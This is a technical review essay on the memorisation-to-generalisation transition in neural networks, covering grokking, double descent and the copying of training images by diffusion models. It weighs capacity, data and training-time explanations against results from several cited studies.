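Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, trained small networks on modular addition and division with 384 combinations of task, width, learning rate, weight decay and share of the possible examples used for training. At a weight decay of 1.0 or more, nearly all of them generalised within 150,000 steps. At 0.1, fewer than 60% did. Among the networks that generalised, the number of steps they needed was roughly proportional to

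H^(−0.27) × D^(−2.04) × η^(−0.50) × λ^(−0.64)

where H is the width, D is the share of examples used for training, η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay.

Doubling the data cut the time to generalise by a factor of about four, while doubling the width cut it by a factor of only 1.2. Kataria concludes that data matters far more than model capacity. This supports the data explanation, but the estimate for width rests on three values (128, 256 and 512), and the formula leaves 27% of the variation unexplained. The formula also predicts how long generalising takes, not how many examples it requires.

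We can roughly answer that second question by fixing the number of steps and solving the formula for D. A tenfold increase in weight decay then halves the data a network needs to generalise within that many steps, while doubling the width reduces it by only 9%. An experimenter who trained every network for the same number of steps would therefore see the onset move with weight decay, even if the critical dataset size stayed the same.

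Too much weight decay prevents learning altogether. In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026), networks with 12,000 parameters learned addition modulo 10 from 80% of the possible sums. The share of runs that generalised was 20% without weight decay, 27% at a decay of 0.01, 90% at 0.1 and zero at 1.0. The sample contained the same amount of information about addition in every case. The runs that generalised without weight decay show that it is not required, which Varma and colleagues acknowledge as the biggest limitation of their theory. They suspect that gradient descent itself similarly tends towards efficient solutions.

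### The number of sightings changes with width and task

If features appear after the relevant inputs have occurred a fixed number of times, that number should not depend on the network. The two-way sweep by Huang and colleagues tests this fairly directly on modular addition. Each of the 113 numbers appears in the first position of about one training sum in 113. A transformer of width 64 needed 3,000 sums, or about 27 occurrences of each number in that position, and one of width 32 needed 4,000, or about 35. The effect of width is modest, as in Kataria's experiments, but a rule based on the data alone predicts no effect.

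The difficulty of the task matters too. With 3,000 training sums, accuracy on unseen sums dipped slightly at widths of 28 to 36. When Huang and colleagues asked for the square of the sum instead, still modulo 113, accuracy fell to zero at a width of 24. They argue that the new task is no harder to memorise, since swapping the two numbers leaves the answer unchanged in both tasks. Each number also appears as often as before, but the general rule is harder. How many times a network must see each number therefore depends on both the task and the network.

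More data can remove double descent. With 2,600 training sums, accuracy on unseen sums fell to zero at widths from 24 to 40. With 4,000 or 5,000, it rose steadily with width. Huang and colleagues explain that as width increases, the number of sums a network can memorise rises, while the critical dataset size, the number needed to favour the general rule, falls. Once the training set is larger than the size at which the two are equal, any network that can memorise every sum also has enough of them to favour the general rule.

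Song and Ye found a similar effect on division modulo a prime. They extended their fitted curves for the two learning times to larger primes, which have more possible divisions, and predicted that above a prime of about 168, no size of network would consistently memorise before generalising. For 197 and 199, none of the sizes they tested did so in all ten runs. A training set for 197 has 19,306 divisions, and each number is divided about 98 times, compared with 56 times for 113. With enough data, networks of every size tested can stop reliably memorising before they generalise. This is some of the best evidence for the data explanation, although a larger prime also gives the network more numbers to represent.

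### Rules mixed with facts

The training sets discussed so far follow a rule in every example. Real data also contain facts that no rule predicts, and the proportion of such facts can change how many examples a fixed-size model is able to fit.

Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, worked this out exactly for a simple case. Each input is a list of d random numbers, labelled +1 or −1. A fraction 1 − ε of the labels follow a rule, the sign of a fixed weighted sum of the input's numbers. The remaining fraction ε are random, so the model can only memorise them. The learner is a linear model with d weights and almost no weight decay.

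Whether the share of random labels affects the interpolation threshold depends on the loss. Squared loss requires an exact output for every example, so the threshold stays at one example per weight, whatever the labels are.

Hinge loss reaches zero as soon as the output has the right sign and a size of at least 1. Each example then rules out some weights but leaves a whole range available. Labels that follow the rule are compatible with one another, since the rule's own weights satisfy all of them. Random labels conflict much sooner. If α is the number of examples per weight, the threshold for large models is the solution of

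1 = α [½ − ((1 − ε)/π) arctan(α(1 − ε)/π)]

| Share of random labels | Threshold with squared loss (examples per weight) | Threshold with hinge loss (examples per weight) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 2.00 |
| 50% | 1 | 2.25 |
| 10% | 1 | 3.81 |
| 1% | 1 | 8.53 |

With hinge loss, a linear model with 1,000 weights can fit about 2,000 random labels, but about 8,530 if 99% of them follow a rule and the rest are random. This threshold grows without limit as the random share approaches zero. Because the threshold changes while the model's size stays the same, the result counts against any version of the capacity explanation that predicts a fixed ratio of examples to parameters. It is compatible with a version that counts bits, because labels that follow a rule contain less information to store. A linear model has no hidden layer, so the result concerns only the threshold, not what a network represents.

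Huang and colleagues trained transformers on 3,000 modular sums together with 3,000 to 6,000 subtractions that had random answers. These networks had to be about 1,570 times larger to generalise on the sums than networks trained on the sums alone. The sums contained the same information about addition in both cases, so the data explanation does not account for the difference. Competition for capacity explains it only in part, because doubling the number of random subtractions had little effect on the size required.

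Farné and colleagues also studied learned representations, using photographs from CIFAR-10. They trained convolutional networks to distinguish cats from dogs, and added 1,228 photographs of cars with random labels, a fifth of the training set. They then froze the hidden layers and refitted only the output weights, with different amounts of regularisation. When the hidden layers were random and untrained, the output weights that classified new cats and dogs best failed to reproduce many of the car labels. With the hidden layers of a trained four-layer network, the best output weights reproduced every car label and also classified new cats and dogs better.

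In that network, the same hidden layer supported both the general distinction and the individual facts. A network can therefore develop features that work on new examples without losing what it stored about particular ones. Farné and colleagues do not know how training produces this representation, or whether the extra depth causes it.

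## The case for training: the change depends on which solution optimisation finds

The training explanation is strongest if the same network, trained on the same examples, can end up storing either those examples or their shared features, because then the sizes of the network and dataset do not settle which it stores. The network's size and the data still determine which solutions exist and how low a training loss each can reach. But an optimiser changes the weights a little at a time, so it may get stuck or run out of steps before it reaches the solution with the lowest loss.

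The toy network with two hidden units got stuck. Diffusion models usually run out of steps.

### The toy network had missed a better solution

At dataset sizes between those where the network stores examples and those where it stores features, the researchers could not tell whether the hidden layer still stored items as directions. This worried them because their framework for interpreting neural networks in general assumes such directions. Jermyn, by then at Anthropic, returned to the problem with Chris Olah and Tom Henighan in July 2023. They trained networks with a variety of learning rates and compared the training losses.

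They concluded that the unclear range came from failed optimisation, which is common when a network has so few hidden dimensions. In their better-tuned runs, memorising gave the lowest training loss up to about 500,000 examples, whereas the earlier networks had started learning features at about 10,000. Between those two sizes, the earlier networks seem to have generalised because their training failed to find a memorising solution that fitted the data better.

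The features lower the loss very little, which makes it less surprising that memorising stays ahead for so long. In the original setup, representing five features lowers the average training loss by only 0.0005. Storing one example perfectly lowers it by 1/T, where T is the number of examples, so five perfectly stored examples match five features at T = 10,000. At T = 500,000, a memorising solution has to lower the loss as much as 250 perfectly stored examples would, but it can do so by lowering the loss slightly on each of a great many examples.

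Jermyn, Olah and Henighan call the change at a dataset size of 500,000 a first-order phase transition. Each kind of solution has its own curve of training loss against dataset size, and the two curves meet at the crossover point. The lowest available loss follows the memorising curve up to that point and the generalising curve after it. This loss is continuous at the crossover, but its slope and the hidden layer that achieves it both change abruptly. A network can end up in one solution when another has a lower loss, much as very pure water can stay liquid below its freezing point. Trained networks can therefore switch solutions at a dataset size far from the crossover point. In the toy experiment, they switched at a size about fifty times smaller.

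The memorising solution also changes gradually before the crossover. Up to about 1,000 examples, the network can store each example separately because two examples rarely share an active feature. At the original sparsity, each of 1,000 examples still shares a feature with about ten others, so the overlap builds up over a range of dataset sizes. As the overlaps multiply, exact storage becomes impossible. The network then groups examples that share features and stores the groups, some in triangular arrangements.

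A direction that stands for a group of similar examples is partway between one that stands for a single example and one that stands for a feature. So the best solution drifts towards shared properties between 1,000 and 500,000 examples, and jumps only after that. The drift fits the data explanation fairly well, since it follows the overlaps in the sample. The rule of ten sightings per feature fits less well, because it puts the change at 10,000 examples, and by the time of the jump each feature has appeared about 500 times. The rule seems to describe when networks trained in a particular way began to represent features, not when features became the better solution.

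This evidence is important but limited. It comes from one short item in a set of research notes, and the item gives no loss values or learning rates. The team asked readers to treat the notes like preliminary results shared at a lab meeting. They also expect such failures to be much less common in more realistic networks.

### Diffusion models generalise first and copy later

A diffusion model would reach its lowest possible training loss by memorising its training images. The network learns to estimate the noise in a noisy image. When the training set is finite, the estimate that minimises this loss moves every noisy image towards a training image, so a network that minimised the loss perfectly would generate only copies.

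Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, studied how networks avoid memorising their training images. They trained networks with 4 million parameters on sets of 128 to 32,768 small grey photographs of faces from the CelebA dataset. At intervals during training, they generated 10,000 images from each network and counted an image as a copy if its distance to the nearest training photograph was less than a third of its distance to the second nearest.

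The networks began to produce good images after about 100,000 training steps, regardless of how many photographs they were trained on. They began to copy those photographs after about 300 steps per photograph in the training set, so copying starts later with a larger dataset. With 1,024 photographs, it should start at about 307,000 steps. The network trained on that many produced no copies at 190,000 steps, but 47% of its images were copies at 1.62 million. The architecture and the photographs were the same at both times, so the difference came from training time alone.

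Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart (2025), in *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*, independently found the same proportional delay and offered an explanation. The training loss is an average over n examples. Features the examples share affect the whole average, so the network learns them at a speed that does not depend on n. To copy one particular photograph, the network has to fit a small region around it. That region contributes only 1/n of the average, so the pressure to fit it is n times weaker and fitting it takes about n times as long.

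They derive this for kernel regression, where the features are fixed in advance. Bonnaire and colleagues derive the same scaling for a network whose first layer is random and never trained. In both theories, a model goes from generalising to memorising without its features changing. The experiments on real networks measured what the models generated, not their hidden layers, so they are strong evidence that training time affects memorisation but only indirect evidence about representations.

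Copying still began later with larger datasets when the networks had seen each of their photographs equally often. A network trained on a larger dataset usually sees each photograph less often in the same number of steps, which could delay copying. Bonnaire and colleagues removed this difference by training networks on 128 to 512 photographs and using every photograph at every step.

Favero and colleagues extended the result to much larger networks and to text. Their image models had about 500 million parameters and were trained on 2,048 to 16,384 colour photographs from CIFAR-10. The model trained on 16,384 photographs produced its best images just before memorisation began, and none of those images were copies. A text model with 165 million parameters, trained on passages from Wikipedia, also began to copy after a time proportional to the size of its training set.

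Their most informative experiment used two models trained on separate sets of 2,048 faces. Starting from the same random noise, the two models generated nearly identical images until memorisation began. After that, each model's images became more like its own training photographs. Before memorisation, the models must have learned properties that the two sets shared.

However, more training cannot supply information that the sample lacks. Favero and colleagues trained models on strings from an artificial grammar, which let them check whether each generated string obeyed the rules. Learning all the rules takes about 4,096 strings. A model trained on 256 strings produced valid ones only once it was copying its training data, while a model trained on 16,384 produced new valid strings well before it began to copy. In a deeper grammar that takes about 10,000 strings to learn, a model trained on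 1,024 learned the simpler rules but never the deepest ones. The sample must therefore still be large enough, as the data explanation holds, but above that size the outcome depends on training time.

### One set of networks, two apparent laws

Bonnaire and colleagues also varied the width of their networks between 16, 32 and 64, which gave about 1, 4 and 16 million parameters. Doubling the width halved both training times. For a network of width W and a training set of n photographs, their results amount roughly to

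steps until good images = 3,000,000 / W

steps until copying = 9,600 n / W

From these formulas we can work out the largest training set that each network would have begun to copy by the time training stops.

| When training stops | Width 16 | Width 32 | Width 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 1 million steps | 1,700 photographs | 3,300 | 6,700 |
| After 4 million steps | 6,700 | 13,300 | 26,700 |
| When each network first produces good images | 310 | 310 | 310 |

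An experimenter who trained every network for a million steps would find that wider networks memorise larger datasets, and might credit their capacity. However, doubling the width would only double the boundary, while roughly quadrupling the number of parameters. If the experimenter instead trained each network until its images were good, the boundary would be at about 310 photographs for every width, as the data explanation predicts. Only the stopping rule differs between the two cases. The formulas rest on just three widths, and Bonnaire and colleagues caution that they have not established the full effect of size, but the table shows why a two-way sweep has to be repeated with different training times.

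The most systematic sweep so far is in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, published in May 2026. Pierre Marion and Yu-Han Wu trained diffusion models on CIFAR-10 and varied one setting at a time.

| Setting | Range | Effect of an increase on memorisation | Effect of an increase on the best images before memorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training images | 2,048 to 16,384 | Starts later, in proportion | Better |
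| Parameters | 3 million to 201 million | Starts sooner | Better |
| Images per step (batch size) | 16 to 128 | Starts after proportionately fewer steps | Worse |
| Learning rate | 0.00001 to 0.0004 | Starts later than a proportional speed-up would predict | Better |

A single ratio of capacity to data cannot explain the results in the top two rows. Adding images and adding parameters have opposite effects on when memorisation starts, but both improve what the model generates before that point. Marion and Wu conclude that the path of training has an effect that a capacity argument omits.

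The learning rate can also have an effect that more training steps would not undo. Marion and Wu describe earlier theoretical work showing that gradient descent cannot settle in a minimum that is too sharp for its learning rate, because each step overshoots. The memorising solution is typically very sharp, so a large enough learning rate rules it out. Their own sweep only partly supports this, since the benefits of a high learning rate appeared during training but not at the end.

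The batch-size result conflicts with that of Favero and colleagues, who found that memorisation began after about the same number of steps whether they used small batches or the whole dataset. In the CIFAR-10 sweep, doubling the batch size roughly halved the number of steps before memorisation began, so the onset depended on the number of passes through the data. The reason for the disagreement is unclear, but the sweep's use of the Adam optimiser and fairly small batches may be part of it.

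Marion and Wu also found a double descent that they could not explain. During training, the statistical distance between generated and real images fell, rose and fell again. This happened whether they compared the generated images with the training set or the test set, so ordinary overfitting cannot be the cause. They suspected that the models learned to remove different amounts of noise at different speeds, but found no meaningful pattern when they examined each noise level separately. The peak did not appear in similar experiments on ImageNet, a larger image collection.

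### Why test error can fall twice during training

For classifiers, different speeds of learning explain epoch-wise double descent rather better. Pezeshki, Mitra and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-scale Feature Learning Dynamics*, worked out the mechanism in a linear model with two groups of features, one of which varies much more than the other. Gradient descent learns a direction faster if the training inputs vary more along it. After t steps, the share of a direction that the model has learned is

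1 − (1 − ηλ)ᵗ

where η is the learning rate and λ measures how much the inputs vary in that direction. Suppose ηλ is 0.1 for a fast direction and 0.001 for a slow one. After 20 steps, the model has learned 88% of the fast direction and 2% of the slow one. After 1,000 steps, it has learned essentially all of the fast direction and 63% of the slow one.

Test error first falls as the model learns the fast features. It then rises as the model overfits, using those features to fit label noise and the part of the labels that depends on the slow features. It falls again once the model starts to learn the slow features. The test error curve is the sum of two learning curves, one for the fast features and a later one for the slow features.

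Weight decay changes this pattern because slow features need large weights. Pezeshki and colleagues show that stopping after t steps has roughly the same effect as adding a weight decay of 1/(ηt), so a strong penalty acts like a short training run. With strong weight decay, the model learned the fast features without overfitting them. With moderate weight decay, its test error fell and then rose, and with very little, the error then fell a second time.

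They found the same three patterns in a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10 with 15% label noise, averaging over 50 random starts. The match is only qualitative, since they did not measure which features the ResNet had learned at each stage. But a 2020 theoretical study by Reinhard Heckel and Fatih Furkan Yilmaz, as described by Pezeshki and colleagues, supports the same explanation. It found that different layers learn at different speeds and that choosing suitable learning rates for different weights can remove the second descent. *Towards Understanding Epoch-wise Double descent in Two-layer Linear Neural Networks* (2024) identifies an additional cause that comes with depth, through which the pattern can emerge in a two-layer linear model but not in a one-layer one.

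In Pezeshki and colleagues' model, the features are fixed and training only sets the weights on them. Epoch-wise double descent, like the model-wise kind, can therefore happen without a change in representation.

### Inside networks trained on wrong labels

Kubo, Uda and Iida (2026), in *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data*, studied what the hidden layers of classifiers do during the two descents. They gave 30% of the CIFAR-10 training images wrong labels and trained three fully connected networks, with two, four and six hidden layers. The layer sizes imply about 4, 9 and 14 million parameters, respectively.

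Only the largest network had a second descent in test loss. For about the first 100 epochs, it fitted the correct labels but not the wrong ones. From then until about epoch 7,000, it also fitted the wrong labels, and its test loss rose. The test loss then fell until training ended at epoch 100,000, although the network still fitted the wrong labels.

To see how a network can do both, Kubo and colleagues compared the average activations for correctly and wrongly labelled images of the same kind, such as frogs labelled "frog" and frogs labelled as something else. The two averages were similar at first and moved apart during training, most in the later layers. The network seems to have developed partly separate routes for images that follow the general pattern and images whose labels it had to memorise. Test images produced activations like those of the correctly labelled training images when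 the network classified them correctly, and more like those of the mislabelled ones when it didn't.

In the largest network, the separation sped up at about epoch 1,000, when the network was quickly learning the wrong labels and its test loss was still rising. The second descent began about 6,000 epochs later, so the peak in test loss does not mark when the hidden layers changed. Separation was also not enough to cause a second descent, because the middle-sized network separated the two groups about as well and never had one.

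Kubo and colleagues found another change that did coincide with the second descent. One unit in the second hidden layer became far more active than the rest, whatever the class of the image. Its activity depended somewhat on what the image showed, but not on the wrong label attached to it. They suggest that this unit helps the network compress the general pattern into a small group of units, leaving the others free to memorise wrong labels. This explanation is plausible but has little evidence so far. They did not report removing the unit to see whether the second descent disappeared, and similar units developed late in training in both smaller networks, which had no second descent.

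A network's test error also depends on its output layer, which may make poor use of a good representation. Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Two Speeds of Learning*, separated these two sources of error. At many points during training, they fitted a new output layer to the activations of the last hidden layer. If the new output layer does much better than the network's own, the hidden layer contains useful information that the network is not using. They also projected the activations onto random dimensions and found the smallest number of dimensions at which a linear boundary could still separate the classes at least half the time. A smaller number indicates a more robust representation.

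In an example of epoch-wise double descent with label noise, the new output layer did better than the network's own on correct labels. The hidden representation also became less robust while test accuracy was falling. During the recovery, wrong labels came to dominate the updates to the output layer. Both the double descent and these warning signs disappeared without label noise. Chou and colleagues attribute the whole pattern to an unusual training recipe.

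These results fit Pezeshki and colleagues' account only loosely. In the linear model, test error recovers because the model learns something new and useful, whereas Chou and colleagues' main finding about the recovery is that wrong labels had come to dominate the updates. Like Kubo and colleagues, they did find that hidden layers change while test performance is getting worse. By contrast, Umar and colleagues, who varied width instead of training time, found that label noise barely affects the hidden layers of very wide networks and does most of its damage just before the output.

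Chou and colleagues found a similar mismatch in grokking, where test accuracy can jump suddenly. Before test accuracy began to rise, the hidden layer had already made between about 5% and 50% of its total improvement in how robustly it separated test examples. A sudden change in accuracy can therefore come from a gradual change in representation.

### Whether a solution exists and whether training reaches it

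A defender of the capacity explanation can accept nearly all of this, because training time determines only whether a network reaches a solution that its size allows. A network too small to store its training set will not store it, however long it trains.

Bonnaire and colleagues themselves expect such a limit: for a network of a given size, a threshold number of training examples beyond which it can't memorise even with unlimited training. In their theoretical model, this threshold equals the number of hidden units. Each hidden unit has one trained weight for every number in an image, so at the threshold the model has one trained weight for every number in the training set. Iurada and colleagues tested this same reconstruction rule on a similar model with fixed features.

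In their experiments on faces, longer training moved the boundary between copying and generalising to larger datasets. They expect the boundary to stop eventually at the size limit, but they have not mapped that limit for real networks. If it does stop there, the table of training times above shows only how the boundary approaches a limit set by capacity.

This reply is right about what is possible, but it explains little about the large models that Favero and colleagues trained. Their largest image set contained 16,384 photographs of 3,072 numbers each, or about 50 million numbers. The models had about 500 million parameters, which by the reconstruction rule is ten times as many as they needed to memorise the set. They did eventually begin to copy, but they generalised first because memorising takes longer.

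Kubo and colleagues' results give the capacity explanation some support. The two smaller networks trained for a million epochs, ten times as long as the largest, and fitted the training labels about as well. They still showed no second descent, so something about the largest network mattered. But it was also deeper, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the number of parameters. And since all three networks could fit the wrong labels, the largest can't have had a second descent because it alone could fit them.

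The toy network could give the reply its strongest support. The researchers located the crossover at about 500,000 examples by comparing the best solutions they could find, so in principle it depends on the network and the data, not on how any one run went. If the crossover moved to larger datasets as the network gained hidden units, capacity would determine which solution is best, even though training determines which one a network ends up with. The July 2023 notes give only this one value, so they do not show whether the crossover moves.

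## Can comparing training losses predict the change? Evidence from diffusion models

In at least one kind of model, the crossover point is directly proportional to capacity. For *On the Edge of Memorization in Diffusion Models*, Buchanan, Pai and colleagues (2025) designed a diffusion model simple enough for them to calculate the training loss of both a memorising solution and a generalising one. They trained about 1,300 versions of it and checked whether copying began where the two losses cross.

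Their hypothesis is that a trained model memorises when a memorising solution of the same size has a lower training loss than the generalising solution. The toy network with two hidden units did not fit this hypothesis. Its two losses cross near 500,000 examples, but it began to store features with far fewer. However, its training had failed to find the solution with the lower loss, so the hypothesis might still hold when training does find it.

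### Why the lowest training loss produces copies

A diffusion model that minimised its training loss perfectly would generate only copies of its training images. The model estimates the clean image from a noisy one, and the estimate with the smallest expected squared error is an average of all possible clean images, each weighted by how likely it is to have produced the noisy image. But the training loss counts only the training images, so the ideal solution averages over those alone. For example, the training set might consist of two one-pixel images, with values 0 and 10, and a noisy pixel might have the value 4. If the noise has a standard deviation of 5, the ideal estimate is 4.0, a blend of the two images. If the standard deviation is 1, the first image is about 22,000 times as likely as the second, and the estimate is 0.0005. As the noise shrinks during generation, the estimate therefore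 approaches a single training image.

A model that is too small to store every example cannot reach this solution. It can store some of the examples and do badly on the rest, or it can learn what all the examples have in common and do moderately well on all of them.

### Where the two losses cross

Buchanan and colleagues drew N training examples, each a list of d numbers, from K round clusters whose centres are far apart. Within a cluster, each number varies around the centre with variance s². Their model has M components, each with its own adjustable centre, and all share one adjustable variance. It removes noise as would be ideal if the data came from M clusters with those centres and that variance. Its capacity is easy to count because each component can store exactly one example.

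If the centres match the K true ones and the variance is s², the model generalises. A larger model can do this too, because its spare components can duplicate others. If the centres equal M of the training examples and the variance is zero, every sample the model generates is a copy of one of those examples.

Let y be the signal-to-noise ratio. With plain added noise, y is 1 divided by the noise variance, so more noise means a smaller y.

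The generalising solution can tell which cluster a noisy example came from, but not which example it was. Its best guess for each number is a compromise between the noisy value and the cluster's centre, which leaves an expected squared error of s²/(ys² + 1). Over d numbers, the loss is

d s² / (y s² + 1)

The memorising solution has almost no error on the M examples it has stored, because in many dimensions noise rarely makes one example look like another. On the other N − M, it outputs a stored example from the same cluster or a blend of several. A blend of many lies near the cluster's centre, at a squared distance of about ds² from the right answer. A single stored example is a separate random draw, at a squared distance of about 2ds². The average loss is therefore

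C (1 − M/N) d s²

with C between 1 and 2. Buchanan and colleagues prove that both expressions are accurate when d is large and N is not exponentially larger still. (With exponentially many examples, the training set would fill the space so densely that copying and generalising would amount to the same thing.)

The two losses are equal when

C (1 − M/N) d s² = d s² / (y s² + 1)

The factor ds² cancels, which leaves

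M* = N [1 − 1 / (C (y s² + 1))]

Neither the number of dimensions nor the number of clusters affects the crossover. The losses below are for 200 examples of 50 numbers each, with s² = 1, y = 4 and C = 1.

| Components (M) | Loss from storing M examples | Loss from generalising |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 10 |
| 100 | 25 | 10 |
| 160 | 10 | 10 |
| 180 | 5 | 10 |
| 200 | 0 | 10 |

Generalising has a lower loss than storing examples when the model has fewer than 160 components. Above 160, storing examples has the lower loss, even though a model with 180 components still has no room for 20 of the examples.

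### The measured transition

Training covers many noise levels, so the losses have to be averaged with some weighting. If A is the weighted average of 1/(ys² + 1), the crossover becomes M* = N(1 − A/C). Buchanan and colleagues fitted the weighting to experiments rather than deriving it. They trained models for 64 combinations of N, d and K, found the model size at which at least half of the generated samples were copies for each combination, and searched for the single weighting that best reproduced those sizes.

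With the fitted weighting, the predicted crossover was at M = 0.8N for every combination, and the trained models matched it to within one or two components on average. With 200 examples, the switch to copying came at about 160 components. A similar switch appeared in a version of the model trained on 100 coloured images of clothing made from four templates, but Buchanan and colleagues did not fit a prediction to it.

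This is strong evidence that the transition happens at a constant ratio of components to examples. The ratio was the same for every combination, although N and K each varied fourfold and d varied twofold. For a fixed model size, the boundary lies at n* = 1.25M, so doubling the capacity doubles n*, as the capacity explanation predicts. However, the models can memorise even when they have room for only four-fifths of the examples.

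The evidence that training losses determine the ratio is weaker. Some choice of weighting can match any ratio between zero and one, so the value 0.8 was fitted rather than predicted. Buchanan and colleagues trained with a weighting proportional to y, which puts nearly all the weight on almost clean images. With that weighting, the formula puts the crossover above 0.999N, so a model would need almost one component per example before storing the examples gave a lower loss. The comparison therefore matches the observed ratio only when it uses a different loss from the one the models minimised.

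A fairer test would vary s², the variance within clusters, which was 1 in all 64 combinations. If all the weight were at y = 4 and C were 1, the formula would put the crossover at 0.5N for s² = 0.25, 0.8N for s² = 1 and 0.94N for s² = 4. The weighting is already fixed, so the formula could not be adjusted to fit the new results.

The starting point of training also matters. Buchanan and colleagues started every centre at a random training example, with a variance of one millionth, because models with random starting values often failed to learn. Small models moved away from this memorising start and ended close to the generalising solution, which is good evidence that they followed the lower loss. But the large models that ended up copying had started close to a copying solution. These runs therefore do not show whether training would have found that solution from elsewhere, and the toy network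 failed to find one. Comparing final losses also does not describe models whose training stops early, such as the face models of Bonnaire and colleagues, which generalised for a long time before they began to copy.

The change inside the models was gradual. As M increased, the learned variance fell roughly linearly, and the learned centres moved steadily away from the true centres and towards training examples. Both trends had begun in models that still generalised. But the generated samples went from almost no copies to almost all copies over a narrow range of sizes. The gradual internal change differs from the jump between two separate solutions that Jermyn, Olah and Henighan described in the toy network. Comparing the losses of two extreme solutions may therefore predict when the outputs switch without describing what the trained model contains.

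### What the hidden units store

The model with M components has no hidden layer that learns features, so it cannot show how a representation changes. The denoising autoencoder in *Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space* has such a layer. When the autoencoder has at least as many hidden units as training examples, it can store each example in its own unit. The version of the paper revised in June 2026 has two further theorems about the same network.

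One theorem applies when there are far fewer hidden units than examples and the examples form well-separated clusters. The hidden units can then divide into groups, one per cluster, with each group representing the main directions in which its cluster varies. A new image activates many units in one group instead of a single unit. The other theorem covers a training set in which some images appear many times. The network can then give each duplicated image its own hidden unit and use the remaining units for shared structure. Similarly, in Jermyn's toy networks, an example that appeared five times displaced a feature.

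If a network is wide enough either to store individual examples or to represent clusters, storing examples gives the lower training loss, which fits the hypothesis of Buchanan and colleagues. A unit that stores an example lets through only the noise along that example's direction, so the remaining error is about σ², the variance of the noise in each dimension. A group of 25 units that represents a cluster lets through noise along 25 directions. If the cluster's variance along each of these directions is much larger than σ², the error is at least about 25σ².

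But the theorems show only that these solutions are local minima, where no small change to the weights lowers the loss, and not that training will reach them. They also require the averages of any two clusters to have a negative inner product, meaning that they point in broadly opposite directions. In the memorising case each example is its own cluster, and at most d + 1 points in d dimensions can meet this condition, so the proof covers only small training sets.

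Experiments fill part of this gap. The researchers trained a network on 10,000 photographs of faces, in addition to the one that stored five. The larger dataset led the network's weights to capture patterns that many faces share, and networks trained this way generated new faces. When the dataset was tiny, training led to the memorising solution from different random starts and with three optimisers. When the photographs overlapped more than the theorem allows, the network stored mixtures of them that together spanned the same images.

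These tests show that training can reach both kinds of solution, but they provide little evidence about what caused the change. The theorems depend on the ratio of width to examples, and the face experiment changed the number of examples, not the width, so the capacity explanation and the data explanation both predict the result. The run on 10,000 photographs also used a tenth of the learning rate, a hundredth of the weight decay and 80 times as many steps. The researchers report that small changes to these settings made little difference, but the differences between the two runs were much larger. Training networks of several widths on the same thousand photographs, with the same settings, would be more informative.

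Large models show a similar contrast between copied and new images. Stable Diffusion v1.4 is a text-to-image model that sometimes reproduces pictures from its training data. The researchers recorded the activations in one of its intermediate layers for 500 generated images that were copies and 500 that were not. Copies produced a few very strong activations, while new images produced more even ones. Using only the standard deviation of the activations, the researchers detected 96% of the copies and wrongly flagged 1% of the new images.

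The same method detected 98% of copies from a model trained on CIFAR-10 and 91% from one trained on part of ImageNet. Those two tests were easier because the researchers counted only images that were either very similar to a training image or clearly different from all of them.

New images and copies also respond differently to changes in the hidden layers. The researchers averaged the activations for 100 images in a particular style and added this average to the activations for another image. As they increased the strength of the addition, new images took on the style smoothly, while copies hardly changed at first and then changed abruptly.

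These results are more relevant than an error curve because they concern representations. A single network can evidently treat some images as stored items and others as combinations of shared properties, so the change need not happen to the whole network at once. The results do not establish that a strongly active unit in Stable Diffusion stores one particular image, as the theorem describes for the small autoencoder. The researchers also did not vary the model's size or training set, so they cannot say why it copies some images and not others, though duplicates are a likely cause.

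### Does the boundary grow as fast as the model?

In the simple model, doubling the number of components doubles the training set size at which the model shifts from copying to generalising. Pham, Raya and colleagues (2025) provide a rough test of this in *Memorization to Generalization*, using U-Nets, the convolutional networks behind many image generators. For each width and dataset, they trained 38 networks on training sets ranging from two images to the full dataset.

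They sorted the generated images into three groups. A memorised image closely matches a training image. A spurious image matches no training image, but the network generates it repeatedly. A generalised image matches neither a training image nor another generated one. In one spurious case, a network trained on pictures of clothes repeatedly generated a shirt with a single sleeve, although the shirts in its training set had two sleeves or none. The term "spurious" comes from work on associative memories, which are networks that store patterns as stable states and develop false stable states when they hold too many patterns.

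Spurious images were most common where the networks shifted from copying to producing new images, so their peak is a convenient marker for the transition. Pham and colleagues compared networks whose first layers had 64 and 128 channels on CIFAR-10 and LSUN-Church, a set of church photographs. The last column below gives the number of parameters divided by the number of values in an image (3,072 for CIFAR-10 and 12,288 for LSUN-Church), which is the reconstruction rule that Iurada and colleagues tested.

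| Dataset | Width | Parameters | Training images at the spurious peak | Images allowed by the reconstruction rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 64 | 8.9 million | 2,568 | 2,900 |
| CIFAR-10 | 128 | 35.7 million | 5,862 | 11,600 |
| LSUN-Church | 64 | 27.4 million | 4,862 | 2,200 |
| LSUN-Church | 128 | 109.7 million | 6,086 | 8,900 |

Doubling the width quadrupled the number of parameters in both cases. The transition moved to larger datasets, as Pham and colleagues expected if storage is limited, but by a factor of only 2.3 on CIFAR-10 and 1.25 on LSUN-Church. The spacing of the tested dataset sizes cannot explain why these factors are below four. Even if each peak were off by one step, the factors would be between about 1.9 and 2.7 for CIFAR-10, and between 1.1 and 1.4 for LSUN-Church.

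So the shift is not proportional to the number of parameters. The reconstruction rule is crude, but it predicts all four transitions to within a factor of about 2.2. It overestimates the effect of network size, though, and the smaller LSUN-Church network passed its transition at more than twice the predicted number of images. Photographs are highly redundant, so a network may be able to reproduce one with fewer parameters than the photograph has values.

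Training time is another possible explanation. Pham and colleagues trained every network on a given dataset for the same number of steps, 500,000 for CIFAR-10 and 800,000 for LSUN-Church. Bonnaire and colleagues' results on faces imply that, at a fixed number of steps, doubling the width doubles the boundary. That agrees with the CIFAR-10 result but not the LSUN-Church one. Training all the networks for several times as long would help separate the two explanations, because the peaks would stay where they are if the networks had already reached their storage limits.

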